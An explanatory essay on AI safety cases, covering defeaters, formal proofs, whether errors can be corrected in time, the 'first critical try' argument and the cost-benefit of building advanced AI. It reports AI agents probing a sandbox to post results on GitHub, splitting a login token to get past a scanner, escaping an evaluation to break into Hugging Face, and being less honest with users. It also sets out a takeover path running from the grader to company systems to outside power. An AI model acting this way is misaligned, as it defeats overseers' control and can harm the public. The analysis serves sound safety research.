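Test results need an explanation of why they are good enough, and a safety case gives one in a form that other people can check. It starts with a claim about safety in a stated setting and breaks that claim down into smaller ones. Evidence supports the smaller claims, and an argument explains why the evidence is relevant and why the smaller claims together establish the main one. A reason to doubt any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument is called a defeater.

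A developer may want to claim that a model will not engage in subversion, meaning covertly working against the developer's intentions, while employees use it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is assessing four such claims at OpenAI. The table adds examples of possible evidence for Apollo's claims and of defeaters, which would undermine them.

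| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Records of the tasks and the scores that graders gave | Nobody inspected some of the training environments |
| Strong tests and mock attacks do not bring out subversion | Results of the tests | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records | The monitors did not cover some of the activity |
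| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials of the monitors on models known to misbehave | Graders read the chain of thought during training |

If the first three claims are true, subversion is unlikely, and if one of them is false, the fourth gives the developer a chance of finding out. The developer can also answer a defeater with more evidence, as OpenAI did when it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to check the effect of its accidental grading. But a model that was very good at hiding its aims could undermine several claims at once, because it might pass the tests, leave no trace in the monitoring records and show no sign of those aims in its reasoning.

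Outside assessment addresses another worry, that the developer might choose the evidence that suits it. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

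Safety cases for the most capable AI systems gained support in 2024. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out an early proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They borrowed the method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where regulators had found that following design rules alone did not make companies think through the safety of their own systems. A safety case treats a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so the method already places the burden of proof on those who say the system is safe.

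Buhl and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a model that anyone can use through a free account. The developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million in any year. Running the model without failure could not establish this, because the 3/n formula would require 30 million failure-free years if each year of use counted as one trial.

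The sketch relies instead on an argument from inability, in which the developer tries to show that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. Experts identify dangerous abilities, and tests check that the model lacks them, with a margin for improvements over the following year. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim the sketch would be good enough even for models of that time.

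The argument that a model is unable to cause harm becomes less useful as models improve, and it can hardly work for a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The developer would instead have to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably show that such systems are safe. They also want independent reviewers, who would need to build the capacity for the work. Some critics doubt that regulators could judge models case by case at all.

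Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very difficult to write and review.

### Criticism and revision in 2026

Engineers who specialise in safety cases have objected to the way AI researchers use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that most proposals for AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing seriously wrong and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm at every stage of its development, not merely because it did not crash in testing.

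Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the developer retires the system. The developer would list the events that could cause harm, eliminate those it could, reduce the risk from the others and record who accepted the remaining risk. In their example, the developer argues that a system will not have a catastrophic impact by examining two dangers, a model that pretends to be aligned and one that can help make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the case describes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

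They also warn against "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to approve a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had criticised AI safety cases on similar grounds, saying that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

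This criticism is persuasive about how to write a safety case, but better methods would not remove the limits on the evidence. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of older industries to work poorly for AI. As a recent example of risk reduction, they cite OpenAI and Apollo Research, who reported cutting the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer can support a rate below 1% with about 300 representative trials without a failure, but Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for a much rarer kind of event.

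OpenAI partly adopted this wider view in its guidelines of 28 September 2026. The company believes developers should produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

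The guidelines include ways of finding defeaters. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a written dissent in which somebody from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply to it. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If somebody discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must carry out a plan to pause all training that depends on the case.

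A veto helps only if the person who holds it recognises a bad argument. The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment inside or outside the company.

Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his concerns is that a list of the remaining risks can leave out the one that matters.

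The people who approve a safety case may also fail to understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that writing a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. It is weaker evidence if an AI writes the case and managers have little time to read it.

They propose that the person making the decision write a statement claiming to understand the decision well enough, and support that claim. The person would have to explain and reason about the decision, the system and the safety argument, predict the effects of changes, and challenge and revise the argument. The statement would also record what the person does not understand and whether it matters. A second document would examine the safety argument itself, including its simplifications. Every model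 of a complicated system leaves something out, so the question is whether the simplified version is true enough for the decision.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two examples. In the first, a fictional robotics company considers letting an AI agent write code for machines that work alongside people. The analysis led them to change both the company's system and its safety case. The second is the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because it involves much greater uncertainty and higher stakes. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not give them to anyone, so nobody yet knows whether a manager who passed would make better decisions. They add that if a highly advanced AI cannot be understood, that might itself be useful for a decision-maker to know.

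### When the safety argument is wrong

A safety case may end with a very small number, but the argument behind the number could be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to take this into account. They were concerned with cases such as the Large Hadron Collider, for which physicists had argued that the chance of a global disaster was minute. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

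P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the estimated risk of catastrophe in a safety case is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the estimate is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

Lowering the claimed risk would barely change the total. If the developer improved the safeguards so that the case supported a risk of one in a billion, the total would still be about one in 1,000. If reviewers instead cut the chance that the argument is unsound from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall to about one in 10,000.

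The 10% is the risk that a person would assign after setting the argument aside, not the chance that an unsound argument has a false conclusion. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety contains a mistake. People disagree about this risk far more than about the arithmetic. If it were 0.1% instead of 10%, the total risk would be about 1 in 90,000.

The chance that an argument is unsound is also hard to estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that the error may lie in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the calculation. Anthropic has already corrected both its risk update and its first judgement about its models' break-ins. These corrections show that assuming a 1% chance of error would not be absurdly pessimistic, but they are too few and too varied to estimate a rate from.

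A second argument can reduce the risk if it relies on different assumptions. Suppose two arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, and either would establish the one-in-a-million figure if sound. If their errors are independent, both are unsound in 1 case in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 90,000. If a tenth of each argument's errors come from a shared assumption, such as the belief that the model did not recognise its tests, the total risk is about 1 in 9,000.

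The same formula applies to arguments that AI will be catastrophic. Karnofsky put the chance of a bad outcome above 90% in the case he imagined. A reader who thought his reasoning had a 50% chance of being unsound, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should estimate it at about 50%. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what the reader would have believed without that argument, which may be higher or lower.

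### What a mathematical proof would guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions, so it doesn't depend on running enough trials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around such proofs. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a bound on the probability of harm, since certainty will often be impossible.

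A proof of this kind could remove many implementation errors. If an engineer mistyped a rule in the program being verified, and the mistake allowed something the specification forbade, the verifier could not produce the proof. The proof would also cover rare combinations of inputs that testers might never try. For a narrow component, such as the software that separates one virtual machine from another, this could be a large gain.

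Errors in the specification would remain. Suppose a developer specifies that a model in training must not open any web page, and a verifier proves that the network rules prevent it. The proof might be flawless, but the model could still send messages out through DNS lookups if the specification did not mention them. OpenAI's DNS incident of 20 September makes this sort of omission easy to imagine. Serious harm to people is much harder to define in a formula than web access, and if the developer got the definition wrong, the proof would not show that the model avoids such harm.

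The world model can also be wrong. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack on WPA2, the system that protected most Wi-Fi networks, even though researchers had proved an important part of it secure years earlier. The proof was correct, but it did not cover what happened when a device installed the same key twice, which an attacker could make it do. Wei Dai had described this pattern in cryptography. An AI that acts in the world would need a model that covers much more than a Wi-Fi connection.

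Finally, people have to run the same system that the verifier checked. An engineer can load an old version or connect a server that must stay disconnected for the proof to apply. The verifier may also contain a bug, although a program that only checks proofs can be small enough for people to examine closely.

Size is also an obstacle. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved some properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models are vastly larger. Feakins and colleagues (2026) wrote that formal methods, which include such proofs, would likely struggle with general-purpose networks because engineers have long doubted how practical these methods are even for more modest software. They did not test this expectation.

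Supporters of guaranteed safe AI offer a partial answer. They argue that nobody needs to prove anything about the whole network, because a verifier could check any plan or control program that an untrusted model writes before anyone uses it. The network's size then matters less, but the guarantee depends entirely on the world model and the specification. The approach is most promising for tasks such as controlling a power grid, where engineers already have good equations and can say what must not happen. No comparable equations exist for a general agent that writes emails, buys services and persuades people.

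As of 2026, proofs can strengthen particular components, but they do not show that a general-purpose AI is safe. The safeguards in OpenAI's guidelines are more ordinary and include reviews of training data, mock attacks on sandboxes and live monitoring.

### Unproven is not the same as unreliable

Showing that a component is unreliable takes far less evidence than showing that it is reliable. If a safeguard fails in three out of ten representative trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is above 8%. Some safeguards have failed such tests. For example, the training of Mythos 5 was plainly not a reliable safeguard in Anthropic's deliberately misconfigured exercise.

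No such result exists for a whole safety scheme around advanced AI. When the break-ins of 2026 happened, developers had switched off or not applied several of their safeguards. The break-ins are therefore strong evidence against running models that way, but weaker evidence against a scheme with every safeguard in place. Whether the full scheme would fail is still a matter of judgement.

The evidence supports the weaker claim in step 3, at least where the possible harm is catastrophic. Nobody has shown that a safety scheme for advanced AI would keep the risk as low as 1 in 10 million a year, the figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and no available method could show this before the system was in use. Testing can show that the rate of ordinary failures is below a less demanding limit, if the trials are representative.

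The lack of a demonstration that a scheme is reliable is poor evidence that it will fail. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 representative trials. A scheme that fails once in a million trials has a 99.7% chance of a clean record, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The second scheme fails a hundred times as often, but a clean record would hardly help the developer tell which one it had built.

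Other industries also use systems whose reliability nobody has fully demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini observed that developers did not usually demonstrate rigorously that software in the most critical roles met its targets. People still flew in aircraft that depended on such software, and each year of flying added to the evidence. An AI developer could likewise learn from use if the early failures were small enough to survive and somebody noticed them in time.

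## Whether errors can be corrected in time

A safety scheme with many mistakes might still be acceptable if AI developers could notice most of them early and repair them, as people do with faults in aircraft. These faults are common, but most don't bring an aircraft down. If an instrument fails, the pilot can usually land, mechanics can find the cause and the airline can check the rest of its fleet.

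Suppose one developer makes 100 errors a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing irreversible harm before anyone repairs it. The total risk is about 0.1% a year. A second developer makes only one error a year, but its system is far more powerful, so the error has a 1 in 50 chance of causing such harm. The second developer's risk is 2% a year, about twenty times the first's.

To correct an error in time, somebody must notice it, understand it, decide to act and fix it before the system does something irreversible. OpenAI had more than six weeks to do this before the break-in at Hugging Face, and most of the delay came from understanding the error and deciding to act. There might be less time with a more capable system.

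### Learning by use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company now sees the first general AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models gradually, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, helps safety. OpenAI used to expect general AI to arrive in one leap, from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. In that case, developers could only practice for this by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2.

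The case for releasing AI models gradually is that theory alone cannot predict every problem, so developers have to see how systems behave in real use. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, its new failures should be only somewhat worse, and developers can use them to improve the next model. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adapt.

OpenAI accepts that this has limits. It says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also says that it may one day restrict a model to trusted users, or release only tools the model has made. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the company would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

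It is hard to know when that point has come. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in the newer post. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer who waits for such evidence before holding back a model will discover some dangers only after the model has caused harm.

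Some people outside the large AI companies also expect errors to be correctable. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the security engineer Zack Korman said he expects security failures to give people many chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of superintelligence (transcript in Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*). He says bad things can happen without causing extinction, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would see the harm growing and still be unable to reverse it. Shapira asked who at these companies had a button to stop everything. Korman replied that another company might raise the alarm, and that the government could destroy the computers with drone strikes if it had to. Korman runs a startup that uses AI to monitor AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in people believing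 that monitoring works.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides a good test of whether errors can be corrected in time. It describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods, then withdrew from its staff for repairs. In one task, the model was supposed to post its results only on Slack, but it also found instructions to submit them on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted the results to GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when it used them. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

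OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. The replay tested the safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted them, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would catch new kinds.

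Even here the correction was incomplete. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already read it, and at least six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. That did no harm because the submission was a better way to train a small language model. If it had been something dangerous, closing the submission would have come too late to keep it from spreading.

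OpenAI was also slow to apply the lesson across the company. It published this account on 20 July, the day it connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. By then it had improved its monitoring of one model, but it had not monitored the evaluation from which the other agents escaped.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that developers cannot learn this way once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. The essay appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but he argues that developers still have to align the first system this powerful on what he calls the "first critical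 try".

The argument then depends on how useful the earlier lessons are. Developers can safely train and test a system of doubtful alignment only where it couldn't do lethal harm, so any good behaviour it learns there has to carry over to a very different situation. Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that it will. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, and a problem that developers suppressed earlier may return. Some problems may not appear until the system is dangerous. For example, developers can't observe how a system would respond to a real opportunity to replace its programmers until it has one.

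He roughly estimates how many problems might appear late. One known problem is that a system might behave well to deceive its developers. If we knew nothing else and guessed that this problem appears about as early as the average one, then around half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after it. Developers can try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory. For this to keep them safe, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

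Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. But he expects that within about two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He would accept a powerful, useful system if its chance of killing over a billion people were less than 50%.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to defeat people and people can still correct it, and "after", when it would win. They compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs after launch. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side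 effect.

Implementation errors strengthen the argument, though it does not depend on engineers being careless. Even a developer with a correct theory of alignment would have to implement it correctly the first time, and some errors at OpenAI and Anthropic have lasted for months.

### If capability and safeguards grow together

Defenders of gradual release reply that there may be no great leap from AI that can't overpower people to AI that can. If each model is a small step beyond the last, most of what developers learned from one should hold for the next. Safeguards can also improve with the models. OpenAI says that criticism written by AI has already helped people notice flaws, that it used its o1 model's reasoning to improve that model's alignment, and that future AI might make formal verification practical on a large scale. The first system able to overpower people would then face safeguards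 that an almost equally capable system had helped to build. OpenAI adds that using intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven".

One answer is that ability can grow smoothly while its consequences change suddenly. Suppose a burglar practises on a copy of a bank's lock and gets slightly better every week. The bank loses nothing for a year, until one night the burglar can open the lock and takes everything. The year without losses was no evidence that the burglar was honest. Similarly, a developer can't tell from a weak model's good behaviour whether it would still behave well if it could defeat attempts to stop it.

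A misaligned AI might make clumsy attempts that leave evidence before it could succeed. Yudkowsky, however, expects such a system to show no sign of misalignment until it is nearly certain of victory. To do that, it would have to judge its chances well and hide its aims while it was still weak. The agents of summer 2026 did not behave this way. They left notes for one another and wrote down much of what they were doing, so at least some dangerous behaviour does show up early. It is harder to know whether all of it does, because well-hidden aims would leave no such record.

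The reply also depends on how fast AI advances. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss a feedback loop in which AI improves the software used to build better AI, without needing more computers. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months. If developers took two months to repair a model at that pace, AI would meanwhile advance as much as it used to in more than three years, and the model would be long out of date when they finished.

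These are personal estimates, and even Erdil's is large enough to matter. The gradualist reply is persuasive if progress stays slow enough for people to fix each problem before the next one arises. It is much weaker in a loop of this kind, where the steps between models may still be small but people have little time to study each model.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

Cappelen and colleagues argue in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" that an imperfect safeguard can be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend should refuse, because the chalk can't prevent her fall but will help her climb higher before it happens.

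The AI version has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

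It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which plausible steps lead to a conclusion most people reject. They don't extend the argument to safety in general. The second and third premises don't apply to sterilising a scalpel, because that doesn't turn it into a more dangerous one. They apply to a scheme like OpenAI's, in which a model that passes its safety review moves to a stage with more access to the world.

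Optimists, one of three groups the paper distinguishes by their response, deny that failure is certain and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Besides the problem of fallible bottlenecks, Cappelen and colleagues point out that precision gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage requires no precision. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the result would be.

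Mitigation accepts that failures will happen and tries to limit the damage. For AI, this could mean containment. The paper replies that undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond is harder than making one. Mitigation can also change when failures happen, which can increase the average damage even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the year in which it happens. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15 instead, the average damage rises to 125.

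Holists say that we shouldn't look only at the first failure. Some expect people to learn from a bad first failure, and others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe. A third group points to cases where the worst disaster will happen anyway. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously save it, because the total falls from 432,000 deaths to 430,000. The paper lists holism as an objection to the third premise, but this example is really an objection to the second, because the first failure is worse while the overall outcome is better.

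Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures that make AI look safe may also attract money that brings the final disaster closer.

The argument is weakest where it treats failure as certain. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a safety measure, but would come later and kill a million with it. The measure then lowers the expected number of deaths only if it has a more than 99% chance of preventing failure altogether. If the later failure would kill only 20,000, a chance above 50% is enough. So the argument can hold despite some doubt about its first premise, but only if the harm grows steeply with delay.

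The climbing analogy also rests on the unstated assumption that a small failure undoes progress. A fall from four feet puts a climber back on the ground, but a developer whose AI causes a small disaster still has its computers, its methods and probably the model. If development continued as before, the world would suffer both the small disaster and the later large one, for 1,010,000 deaths instead of a million. Withholding safety measures helps only if the early disaster makes people stop or become much more careful. The anti-safety argument therefore depends on people learning from small failures, as does the case for gradual release.

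Cappelen and colleagues allow for two other possibilities. The first is that a large failure would make people give up AI for good when a small one would not. They call this somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. The second is that the climber has handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she does fall. With handles, climbing could be a great idea even though she would fall from higher up. An automatic pause that stops a training run at the first sign of an escape might work this way. It can prevent some disasters and cut others short, though a fast enough system could do its damage before the pause took effect.

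### How small risks add up

A developer has to avoid an irreversible disaster every year, so even a small annual risk accumulates. If the risk is 1% a year and never changes, the chance of at least one such disaster in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 300 years it is about 95%.

Suppose instead that the risk is 1% a year for the first decade, 0.5% a year for the second, and keeps halving every ten years. The yearly risks then add up to 10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …), which is 20%. The chance of disaster over all future time is slightly lower, about 18%, because each year's risk applies only if disaster has not already happened. More than half of that 18% falls in the first decade.

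The risk would stay constant only if new dangers cancelled out every improvement in safety. This could happen if developers used each improvement as a reason to build something more powerful, or if less careful developers kept entering the field. The risk would keep halving only if the lessons from past errors lasted, reached every developer who could cause a disaster, and outpaced the growth in what AI can do. The risk would also need to have no lower limit. If human error kept the yearly risk from falling below 0.1%, the chance of disaster over the next thousand years would be at least 63%, even if the first century had gone well.

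The first-critical-try argument implies a different risk curve, which stays close to zero until a system can overpower people and then jumps. If risk follows that curve, a run of safe years is poor evidence about when the jump will come.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano says that the risk of a takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the cumulative risk would pass 63% within ten years. But he ties much of the danger to the period when AI might start improving itself very rapidly, so there is no reason to assume the same risk every year.

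### Two readings of summer 2026

People who see the incidents of 2026 as warnings that worked can point out that the harm was limited and that developers found the causes, paused work and rebuilt their safeguards. The September escape at OpenAI did less harm and brought a faster response, and two newer Anthropic models did better than Mythos 5 in the deliberately misconfigured test.

Christiano sees the same events as part of an "escalating conflict" between people and the AI systems they build, in which penalties for cheating sometimes produce better cheats. In his lectures, he says that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. He agrees that the incidents caused "very small-scale harms", but says that more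 powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks might cause irreversible harm (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*).

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz thinks many people disagree with Christiano mainly about whether an incident like this could escalate. If a task is hard enough, an AI's best option may be to take control of the program that grades it. If people would object, it has a reason to take control of the company's systems too, preferably without anyone noticing. It might then seek power outside the company to protect what it has gained. Mowshowitz also says the process could stop if the AI got its reward and wanted nothing more, if it decided that the next step was too risky, or if people noticed while they could still reverse the damage.

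The two sides also disagree about how easy it would be to shut such a system down. Korman imagines the government sending drones. Christiano thinks a capable AI could recruit human allies and set people with different aims against one another. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's point that, during a dramatic government crackdown, ordinary people might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government or company was abusing its power. The July agents had no need to try anything like this, so the incident provides little evidence about which of them is right.

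The record of repairs is mixed. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only about a day once testing resumed. The September response was better, but it is only one case, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than the model before it. If the warnings are working, later incidents should do less harm and developers should catch them sooner, even as models become more capable. If the conflict is escalating, repairs should fail sooner and each round should involve more serious behaviour. A handful of incidents over a few months is too little evidence to show which is happening, especially as developers have also been looking harder for problems.

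Governments may need a much larger warning than engineers do. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI risk company Gladstone AI, expect the United States and China to agree on a slowdown only after what they call an AI Chernobyl. Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* gives the example of an incident that cuts off electricity to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. Such a disaster could lead to a correction only if both governments were still able to act.

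## When a chance of failure is a reason not to build

Even a developer that corrected most of its errors in time would face some chance of an irreversible disaster. According to step 5 of the argument, people should therefore not build advanced AI. Whether that follows depends on how much they would gain if the safety scheme worked, how much they would lose if it failed, and how well they would do without advanced AI.

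Let B be the benefit if the scheme works, L the loss if it fails and W the value of not building, all measured from people's present situation. If the chance of failure is p, building has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. This is more than W if:

p < (B − W) / (B + L)

Suppose success is worth 100, failure is worth −300, and not building is worth 0. Building is then better if the chance of failure is below 25%. If not building is worth 50, because science and medicine would keep improving anyway, the limit drops to 12.5%. Not building could also have a negative value, for instance if engineered pandemics became a growing danger that only advanced AI could stop. If it is worth −50, the limit rises to 37.5%.

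W is easy to leave out. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make today's AI possible, told the Guardian in October 2026 that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over (凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports the interview in Chinese). Nobody would for a trip to the shops, but somebody with a burst appendix and no other way to reach a hospital might well get in, because staying at home would be worse. Hinton himself is unsure whether developing AI is better than not developing it. He thinks it could lead to a wonderful future but also that people might have been better off never developing it, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

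### Building now, later or never

People can also build later, when the risk may be lower. Take the same figures and suppose the chance of failure is 20% today. Building now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. Suppose a delay would cut the chance of failure to 10% but take c off the benefit, because the benefit arrives later. Building after the delay is then worth:

0.9 × (100 − c) − 0.1 × 300 = 60 − 0.9c

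This is more than 20 as long as c is less than about 44. If people suffered the loss from the delay even when the scheme later failed, the limit would be 40.

Now suppose that never building is worth 50 and the delay takes only 5 off the benefit. Building now is worth 20 and building after the delay is worth 55.5, so a 20% risk is a good reason to delay building but not to give it up permanently. If the risk stayed at 20% however long people waited, never building would be the best of the three options.

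These figures are invented, and a real decision needs some way of comparing wealth, years of life and the end of humanity. Two detailed attempts at this comparison have produced very different results.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his first model, the AI raises each person's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it runs. He made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.

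He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. That is worth doing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so at some point they should switch the AI off.

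That point depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to people, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion, or γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they already are. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's units, an average American is at 6 today and could never get above 7, even with unlimited wealth.

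With γ at 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57% and accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI's yearly extinction risk were 2% instead of 1%, the society should never switch it on at either value of γ. Running the AI would be worthwhile only if a year of life were worth less than five times a year's consumption, and it is already worth six times as much.

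Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying in any year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

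| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 shows why longer lives matter much more than wealth. Under Jones's formula, the future without AI is worth 325 units. Growth of 10% raises this to 341.7, and even unlimited consumption raises it only to 350, because people already get most of the value that consumption can provide. If AI also halves the death rate, the total rises to 458, since each extra year of life is worth almost as much as the last. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

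The 29% limit comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, so a risk below 29% doesn't by itself justify adopting now. At 29%, the two options are equally good. If a delay could bring the risk down to 10%, adopting AI afterwards would be worth 412 units, minus whatever was lost by waiting. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling, and says that his calculations apply once it can fall no further. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction would be worse, and on their view the limit should be lower.

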